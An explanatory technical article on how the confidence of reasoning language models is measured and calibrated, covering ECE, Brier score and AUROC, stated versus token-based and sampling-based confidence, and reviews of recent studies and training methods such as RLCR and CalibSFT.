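# Measuring the confidence of reasoning models: one number from a long reasoning trace, and how well it is calibrated

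## What a confidence number is, and how its calibration is scored

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. The written working, or reasoning trace, can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. A confidence number is a value from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the model's answer is correct. People can use it to decide whether to accept the answer, check it, or pass the question to a person or a larger model. The model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

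Older kinds of neural network, such as image classifiers, produce a confidence number along with the answer. A classifier with 100 possible labels divides a total probability of 1 among them, and its confidence is the probability of the winning label. A language model instead produces a probability distribution for each next token. A trace of 5,000 tokens involves 5,000 of these distributions, and many of them only affect minor wording, such as whether the next word is "so" or "therefore". None of them is designed to give the probability that the final answer is right, so researchers use several methods to extract a confidence number from the model's output.

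Researchers can ask the model how sure it is after it finishes thinking (stated confidence). They can look up the probability of the final-answer token given the completed trace (answer-token confidence), or compute a score from the token probabilities of the whole trace. They can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer (sample agreement). They can also search the trace for hedges, words such as "maybe" that signal doubt. Some train a probe, a small additional model that predicts correctness from the network's internal activations (hidden states).

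Let x be the question, r the reasoning trace and a the answer. When a model also reports a confidence number c, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents its response as the triple (r, a, c). An automated checker compares a with the known solution and records z = 1 if the answer is right and z = 0 if it is wrong. All the scores below need only the pairs (c, z), however c was obtained.

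### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The formal condition for perfect calibration is

Pr(answer correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate perfect calibration with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They add that no practical system is perfectly calibrated, and that the probability of being correct at an exact confidence can't be computed from a finite set of answers, because confidence varies continuously. A test set may contain only one answer with confidence 0.8137, so the measured accuracy at that confidence would be either 0 or 1.

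The usual approach is to group answers with similar confidence into bins. Guo and colleagues divide the 0-to-1 scale into equal intervals and compute the accuracy and average confidence of the answers in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, as when only 70% of answers given at 0.9 confidence are right, and points above it show underconfidence.

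As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a model may lie on the diagonal in bins that contain almost none. Researchers therefore often add a histogram of the confidence values. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for two related models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not produce long traces, placed more than 80% of its answers in the bins centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, used a wider range and lay close to the diagonal above 60%, though its confidence rarely went below 55%. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) treats a model whose confidences all fall in a narrow range as uncalibrated for practical purposes,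 since the number then gives a user nothing to act on.

### Three scores

Most papers condense the diagram into one or more scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 74%.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

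ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Yaldiz and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

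ECE can also improve without any change in the confidence values. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE falls as accuracy rises. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points, but the confidence values still clustered near 1. They attribute most of the fall in ECE to the better accuracy.

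**The Brier score** does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence of each answer and its correctness:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_j (c_j − z_j)²

The Brier score for a right answer at 0.9 confidence is 0.01, and for a wrong one it is 0.81. The mean over the 100 answers is 0.194, and lower is better. Calibration alone does not bring the score to zero. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, the ideal confidence is p, which still gives an average score of p(1 − p), or 0.21 for p = 0.7. Any gap between the confidence and p raises the average above this minimum, a fact that Wang and colleagues use in their analysis of training. A Brier score of 0.2 may therefore be excellent on a hard benchmark and poor on an easy one.

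**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The example has 74 right and 26 wrong answers, which make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties in 940, so the AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924 = 0.59. The model's confidence is therefore little better than chance at identifying its mistakes, even though its ECE of 0.08 looks respectable.

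The scores come apart further if one keeps the same 100 answers and changes only the confidence values.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| Each original value halved | 0.35 | 0.310 | 0.59 |

Giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy produces a perfect ECE but no discrimination. Wang and colleagues cite this case as their reason for reporting AUROC too. The constant value's Brier score is also slightly better than that of the original values, because the original model's overconfidence worsens its score more than its weak ability to tell the groups apart improves it. Halving every value ruins calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, since the order of the answers stays the same.

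Brier score and AUROC can also rank real models in opposite orders. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a better Brier score than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (0.216 against 0.256) but a worse AUROC (0.633 against 0.681). They attribute such reversals to the answer options. Non-reasoning models tended to report 95% confidence when their result appeared among the options, and 85% when it did not and they had to pick the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues regard the resulting AUROC as unearned. That seems a little harsh, because failing to find one's own result in the list is real evidence of a mistake, but the advantage would disappear on questions without options. The example also shows how much two closely spaced confidence values can raise AUROC.

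### Where the uncertainty sits

The scores treat c as given. With a reasoning model, the prior question is which probability c is supposed to be. A model that samples its tokens can produce many different traces for the same question, and some may end in different answers. The overall probability that it gives answer a to question x is a sum over all the traces it might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

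The factor P(r | x) is the probability of writing trace r, and P(a | x, r) is the probability of stating answer a after writing that trace. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) treat the trace as a hidden variable that must be averaged over. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for picking the best of several candidate traces, calls the logarithms of these factors "reasoning confidence" and "answer confidence".

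Answer-token confidence is the last factor, P(a | x, r), for the one trace that the model happened to write. Yaldiz and colleagues define it as the probability of the decision token given the question and every token before it. It leaves out the chance that another attempt would have gone differently. Phan and colleagues treat this factor as always 0 or 1, on the ground that good working leaves no doubt about the answer it leads to. If they are right, all the uncertainty lies in P(r | x). Measurements on trained models come close to this, with most answer-token probabilities near 1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also describes how a trace that has already converged on a conclusion pushes the answer-token probability towards 1.

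The probability of the trace, P(r | x), can't be used directly as a confidence either. A trace of 1,000 tokens that each had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, even if its reasoning is sound. Scores over the whole trace therefore need some form of averaging or selection.

Sample agreement, the share of sampled traces that reach a given answer, estimates the left-hand side, P(a | x). The estimate is noisy when there are few samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a procedure to raise accuracy by sampling many traces, discarding the working, and taking a majority vote over the answers. Each trace gets one vote because sampling already produces likely traces more often than unlikely ones. Also weighting each vote by the raw probability of its trace lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B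 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 59.9%. Strictly, the vote share estimates an answer's probability under the sampling settings used, which in this experiment favoured likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own distribution does.

Neither side of the equation depends on which answer is correct. P(a | x) is the probability that the model *gives* answer a, and a model with a fixed misconception can give the same wrong answer every time. Calibration scores test empirically whether any of these probabilities can also be used as the probability that the answer is right.

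Stated confidence is not part of the equation, so it need not agree with either factor. The model writes it after the trace and the answer, as additional text that depends on both.

### One question, three numbers

For example, a model might attempt a multiple-choice question ten times, with six traces ending in A and four in B. Each time it answers, it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter it chooses. After one of the traces that ended in A, a researcher asks the model how sure it is, and it writes 85%.

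Answer-token confidence for that response is 0.99, and stated confidence is 0.85. Sample agreement for A is 6/10. Averaging the letter probabilities over the traces gives nearly the same estimate of P(A | x), (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.598, if the remaining 0.01 always falls on the other letter. The three methods give different confidence numbers for one response, and each number is correct for what its method measures.

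A confidence number from a single trace can depend on which trace the researcher picks. If the researcher had picked one of the other four traces, answer-token confidence would have been 0.99 for B, and the model might well have written 85% for B too. Two incompatible answers cannot both have a probability of 0.99, so at most one of those readings can be close to correct. The agreement shares, 0.6 and 0.4, do add up to 1.

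Whether 0.6 is the correct value depends on how often the majority answer is right across many questions with the same six-to-four split. If it is right in 60% of several hundred such questions, sample agreement is calibrated in this region. If it is right in 85%, agreement was underconfident and the stated 0.85 was better. A single question can't settle this and shows only the Brier penalty each number would receive. If A is correct, the penalties are 0.0001 for 0.99, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.0225 for 0.85. If B is correct, they are 0.98, 0.36 and 0.72.

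One must also choose whether the number describes the model's success rate on the question or the correctness of a particular answer. If A is correct, the model succeeds on this question 60% of the time, so 0.6 is a fair confidence for any attempt before its answer is known. A number that describes the particular answer should instead be high for the six attempts that ended in A and low for the four that ended in B. Wang and colleagues train models to state their confidence, and their training target is the average of the success rate and the correctness of the response, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In this example, the target would be 0.8 for each trace that ended in A and 0.3 for each that ended in B.

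### What each reading requires

Which of these numbers a researcher can obtain depends on their access to the model. *SelfDoubt* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compares methods by their cost and by what they require.

| Reading | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt that asks for a number | One run |
| Hedges in the trace | The text of the trace | One run |
| Answer-token confidence | The probability of the answer token | One run |
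| Trace-wide token confidence | The probabilities of the tokens in the trace | One run |
| Sample agreement | The final answers of repeated runs | As many runs as samples |
| Probe | Hidden states and a trained probe | One run, after training |

Pandey and colleagues drew ten samples per question for the sampling methods they tested, which takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer. That is a lot of compute when traces run to several thousand tokens, although the method needs only the answers.

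Many commercial services make some of the other readings impossible. OpenAI does not show the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, though developers can request a summary and see how many reasoning tokens a response used. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and newer models omit even the summary unless a developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the raw thoughts. Pandey and colleagues add that commercial interfaces do not provide probabilities for reasoning tokens, so scores that need them for the whole trace can't be computed.

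A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace when counting hedges. Anthropic uses a different model to write its summaries, so which hedges remain depends partly on that model. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35.4% of responses from three commercial models with summarised traces, against 17.7% for four models whose full traces they could read. The models differ in other ways, but Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap to the summarising.

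Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove these limits. OpenAI has released one such family, gpt-oss. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the full trace and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer it for now. If a hosted model hides its trace, a user can still ask for a stated confidence or pay for repeated runs.

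## Asking the model how sure it is after it has thought

Stated confidence requires only a single run and the model's text output, so it works even with hosted models that hide their traces and token probabilities. Yoon and colleagues also see an advantage in being able to use the same prompt on any model, whereas probes often need retraining when the model changes.

The probability of the answer token mostly reflects the trace's conclusion, while confidence stated afterwards could also reflect how hard that conclusion was to reach, including abandoned approaches, failed checks and rival answers. Most of Yoon and colleagues' experiments address whether models use the trace in this way.

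### How researchers ask for the number

Yoon and colleagues prompt the model to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and pick one of ten confidence labels. Each label comes with a range, from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A reasoning model is supposed to do all of this inside its thinking block and write only the answer and the label afterwards. Three of the six reasoning models they tested rarely assessed their confidence. Only four of 100 sampled traces from one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen, contained any explicit reasoning about confidence. Yoon and colleagues let these three models finish their traces and then made them continue from a fixed opening ("Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process ..."). The confidence reported for half of the reasoning models therefore depends on added text that an ordinary user would not supply.

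Wang and colleagues also tell the model to analyse its confidence while it thinks, but the model writes the number after its final answer, as a probability with two decimals. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, ask for an integer directly after the answer. They don't ask the model to reason about its confidence, so that only the scale changes between their conditions.

Another option is to ask about confidence in a second turn, after the model has answered. Yoon and colleagues tried this on the non-reasoning models, partly because the forced continuation had given some reasoning models an extra round. It generally didn't help. On TriviaQA, the ECE of GLM-4 rose from 0.084 to 0.150, and the AUROC of Qwen2.5-Instruct fell from 0.769 to 0.714. Qwen3 with thinking off barely changed. With a reasoning model, the trace must also stay in the context for the second turn. If the interface drops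 it, the model has to judge its answer without seeing its reasoning.

A parser must then turn the text into a number. Dai and Wang exclude responses that break the required format. In their pilot runs, about 8% of responses contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" until they explicitly asked for an integer. Yoon and colleagues instead rerun the model to get a usable response, which keeps every question in the test. The conversion also matters because each format has its own maximum value.

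| Format | Used by | Top response | Confidence that enters the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled ranges | Yoon and colleagues | "Almost certain" | 0.95 |
| Integer from 0 to 100 | Dai and Wang | 100 | 1.00 |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | Wang and colleagues | 9 | 1.00 |
| Low, medium or high | Wang and colleagues | high | 0.75 |

Suppose a model is right on 95% of a set of easy questions and always gives the highest confidence response. Its ECE is 0 with the ten ranges, 0.05 with either number and 0.20 with the three words. The model behaves the same way each time, so the differences come entirely from how its responses are converted to probabilities.

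### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. For Qwen3, they compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall. The other four are a mathematical and a non-mathematical set from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

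The factual datasets were included because long reasoning does little for accuracy on them, so a difference in calibration can't simply be a by-product of better answers. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct had similar accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%) but had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). An ECE of 0.209 is still poor, and all the reasoning models were clearly overconfident on NonambigQA, where they answered only about half of the questions correctly.

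Across six models and six datasets, Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model beat its counterpart on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 settings. In the three exceptions they discuss, the reasoning model had lower AUROC. These were GLM-Z1 on both mathematical sets and EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. The count of 33 is correct for the Brier score and AUROC, but it falls to 32 with ECE, which their full results also include. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

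A more serious problem is that all 24 figures for QwQ (accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC on each of the six datasets) match those for Qwen3 in thinking mode to three decimal places. Two separately trained models would hardly produce this by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. Yoon and colleagues repeat the count of 33 in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. Without the six doubtful settings, reasoning models win 27 of 30 on the Brier score and AUROC, or 26 of 30 if ECE counts as well, so the proportion hardly changes.

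The duplication is a bigger problem for Yoon and colleagues' argument that the reasoning, rather than some other difference between the models, improves calibration. They use Qwen3 as evidence because it is the only pair in which the same network answers with and without long reasoning. If the duplicated figures belong to QwQ, the main comparison contains no result for Qwen3 in thinking mode. Their tests of other answer formats do contain separate figures for it. When the prompt offered the labels without the probability ranges, thinking mode lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. These results still support the argument for factual questions, but the figures supporting it for the multiple-choice benchmarks may belong to another model.

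The variants also show how much the 0.129 and 0.042 figures depend on the setup. The table gives results for the same two models on TriviaQA.

| Set-up | ECE, Qwen2.5-Instruct | ECE, R1-Distill-Qwen | AUROC, Qwen2.5-Instruct | AUROC, R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled ranges | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Labels without ranges | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| A probability, written directly | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
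| Ten ranges, average of five resampled question sets | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.774 | 0.789 |

The reasoning model is ahead in every row, but the gap in ECE varies from 0.087 to 0.011. Resampling the questions alone reduces it to 0.049. When both models write a probability directly, the reasoning model loses nearly all of its calibration advantage, though it becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On NonambigQA, some results reverse with this format, and GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306 compared with 0.217 for GLM-4. Yoon and colleagues conclude that free-form probabilities suit language models badly and that reasoning models still generally do better. Their data also support the narrower claim that the large gains in ECE depend partly on offering the model ten labelled options.

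Decoding has a smaller effect. The main experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, but developers usually recommend some randomness for reasoning models. With its recommended sampling setting, R1-Distill-Qwen had an average ECE of 0.070 on TriviaQA over five runs. Its AUROC of 0.767 was no better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's under greedy decoding.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to help the non-reasoning models with better prompts. One asked for four candidate answers with a confidence for each, and they kept the most confident answer. Another asked the model to split its reasoning into four steps and state its confidence after each. With the stepwise prompt, Qwen2.5-Instruct reached an ECE of 0.107 on TriviaQA, still far above 0.042. There were a few exceptions to the general pattern. For example, EXAONE-3.5-Instruct with the stepwise prompt had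 a lower ECE on NonambigQA than EXAONE-Deep (0.269 against 0.288).

### Confidence while the trace grows

If a model draws on its reasoning when it states its confidence, the confidence should become more accurate as the reasoning proceeds. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its tokens in steps of 10%. At each cut they closed the thinking block and had the model give its answer and confidence immediately.

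In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in the trace, but its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it mentioned Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

On average, the reasoning models' Brier scores on NonambigQA also fell steadily as the trace grew. Straight lines fitted to the eleven readings showed significant improvement on TriviaQA and NonambigQA for most of these models and metrics. The main exception was the ECE of Qwen3 in thinking mode. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and a few got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were lowest before they had written any working. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the improvement came mainly from the confidence values.

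The starting point of these curves calls for some caution, because a reasoning model is trained to think before it answers and a cut at 0% removes that thinking. Without any trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.206 on TriviaQA, worse than the 0.176 of Qwen2.5-Instruct in its normal mode. With the full trace, it reached 0.157. Part of the improvement over the trace therefore makes up for an unusually bad start, and only the rest puts the reasoning model ahead of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

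The curves also end where the model stopped on its own. To see what happens beyond that point, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait," to the end of the finished trace and had the model continue. This did not reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity, and later studies even find harm from longer thinking. In a further test, the advantage of reasoning models over their non-reasoning counterparts grew with model size.

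### Which parts of the trace matter

Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model to state its answer and confidence from the edited text. In one edit, they deleted the forced passage about confidence. In two others, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the trace. One rewrite removed hedges and changed as little else as possible. The other removed detours, such as alternative answers and backtracking, and kept only the steps that support the final answer. Yoon and colleagues checked 100 rewritten traces of each kind by hand and judged 91 of the first kind and all 100 of the second acceptable.

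| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA Brier | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
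| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

Deleting the passage about confidence made little difference, so the forced continuation does not account for most of the gain. The model's confidence seems to depend more on its reasoning about the question than on explicitly considering how sure it should be.

On TriviaQA, removing the hedges made calibration worse (ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109) but ranking better (AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837). Without them, the model almost always reported either 95% or 65% confidence. Its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong, so the two groups were well separated, but 65% was much too high. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and ranking, barely changed. The hedges seem to have helped the model set its confidence at the right level but not rank its answers.

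Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the restriction to two values, but that can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy rises with confidence, merging neighbouring values lowers AUROC or leaves it unchanged, because it creates ties between right and wrong answers that the finer scale would have put in the correct order. The edit must therefore have moved some right answers above wrong ones. Perhaps the original hedges were partly noise, since a model may write "I'm not 100% sure" about things it knows well. Or GPT-4.1, which had to turn tentative sentences into firm ones, may have let some of its own knowledge into the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

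Removing the detours had the largest effect, worsening all three scores on both datasets. ECE on TriviaQA reached 0.161, slightly worse than with no trace at all. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and revising earlier steps contribute most to calibration. But in the example they print, the edit also removes the hedges along with the rival countries, and cuts a five-paragraph trace about a Danish order of chivalry to three short paragraphs. The result shows that a trace containing only the case for one answer makes the model overconfident. It is less clear how much of this comes from the missing alternatives, the missing hedges or the shorter text.

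They also ran the reverse experiment, giving the non-reasoning models three traces from R1-Distill-Qwen as examples to imitate. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029. ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. The starting figures match those from the two-turn prompt, which had made GLM-4 much worse. GLM-4's gain is about half as large when measured against its single-turn ECE of 0.084. All three models still improved on their single-turn ECE and Brier scores on both datasets, though the AUROC of Qwen2.5-Instruct on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

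In the NeurIPS abstract, Yoon and colleagues describe this last result as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source" of the gains. The examples don't fully isolate it, because they teach a model to hedge as well as to explore alternatives, and hedges alone affected ECE in the editing experiment. Still, the truncated traces, the edits and the imitation test together are good evidence that stated confidence depends on the content of the trace, at least for factual questions and models of this size.

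### A few round numbers

The main objection to stated confidence is that models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang asked six models to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on 1,000 questions from MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two each from Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Averaged over the datasets, each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its confidence reports. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, while GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those.

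The counts of repeated values are straightforward, but the accuracy figures look doubtful. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8K problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, while Wang and colleagues measured 94% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Frontier models shouldn't do so much worse on school mathematics, so there may have been a fault in the prompt, the answer extraction or the grading. If the grading marked correct answers as wrong, the overconfidence on GSM8K would look larger than it is.

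Dai and Wang then kept the question and wording fixed and tried upper limits of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for the scale. The 0–20 scale gave the best results. All six models had lower ECE on it than on 0–100, with ECE falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example. However, ECE on such clustered values also changes with the number of bins.

This result is odd at first sight because the 0–20 scale gave the models no useful extra precision. Each step on it is five percentage points, and the models already gave multiples of five in 89% to 97% of their reports on the 0–100 scale. But they spread their reports differently over the same steps. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports, which measures how varied they are, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits. Dai and Wang suspect that models favor numbers such as 95 and 100 because they are so common in training text,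 and the 0–20 scale contains fewer such numbers.

Results with unusual ranges support this explanation. With a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 71% to 83% of the reports. With a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' reports stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. With a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. A model that converted an internal estimate to the scale it was given should handle these ranges better.

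For these comparisons, Dai and Wang prefer meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that they compute in an unusual way. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Meta-d′ measures the quality of the observer's confidence ratings in the same units. It is the d′ at which an observer who used all the available information would give ratings as informative as the observed ones. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the information behind the answers also reaches the confidence ratings, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it does.

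In Dai and Wang's formulas, both quantities come from the confidence values:

d′ or meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold, F is the share of wrong answers above it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a z-score. Meta-d′ and d′ differ only in the threshold, which is 0.9 or 0.95 for meta-d′ and what they call the model's own decision criterion for d′. Neither measures task performance independently of confidence, so the 0.92 ratio of meta-d′ to d′ that they report for GPT-5.2 doesn't show that the model's confidence captures 92% of what it could know about its own correctness. Their published averages also imply a d′ of 1.9 to 2.0 for all six models, although the models' accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. Because d′ barely varies, the ratio adds almost no information to meta-d′.

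Their meta-d′ is still a legitimate measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at one cut-off, but the fixed cut-off complicates comparisons between scales. Confidence above 0.9 means 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. This may partly explain why the coarsest scales did poorly. The evidence for preferring 0–20 to 0–100 is therefore decent on calibration but weaker on discrimination, for which they don't report AUROC on each scale.

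Dai and Wang also did not ask for long reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that think first. Wang and colleagues tested three small models that do, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. They collected ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems, and the models stated their confidence after the trace and the answer. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was mostly high for wrong answers too. A long trace does not by itself prevent overconfidence, which Yoon and colleagues also found in reasoning models, in a milder form.

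### Training a model to use the whole scale

A developer who can retrain the model might reward it for accurate confidence. One such method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning and gives each response the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. The reward is thus one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that this reward can't easily break up the clustering because of the confidence prior, their term for the distribution of confidence values that the model writes before this training begins.

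Their argument concerns the size of the training signal. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes the confidence value c_i in a given situation, u_i the expected calibration reward for that value, and J the average reward over all the values it might write. The gradient on the model's score (logit) for c_i is

∂J/∂η_i = π_i × (u_i − J)

A value that the model almost never writes gets almost no push, however good it would be. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 30% of the time, and the model writes 0.95 for 99% of these answers and 0.3 for the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then about 0.004. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as large.

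The training runs fit this account. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, and eight attempts at a question produced about five or fewer different confidence values. The trained model's accuracy was 39 points lower on the hard MinervaMath set than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

CalibSFT, their remedy, is an extra round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues let the model answer each training question 50 times and replace the confidence it wrote in each response with the target they build from its success rate and whether that response was correct. The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. To spread the training data over the scale, they draw 349 responses for each of 100 target values. The model then learns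 the confidence from all the responses but the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

They tested the method on eight sets of mathematics problems, the kind of task used in training, and eight sets of other questions. The figures are averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
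|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR worked best, and CalibSFT also improved the average results of the four other reinforcement-learning methods tested. Across all five methods and 16 datasets, it lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases. But the supervised stage alone can worsen calibration. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B answers about 94% of questions correctly, it raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. With so few wrong answers, overconfidence could account for at most about 0.05 of the final ECE, so the model must have become badly underconfident. This is a plausible side effect of training data in which low confidence is as common as high. Applying RLCR afterwards lowered the ECE on GSM8K to 0.028.

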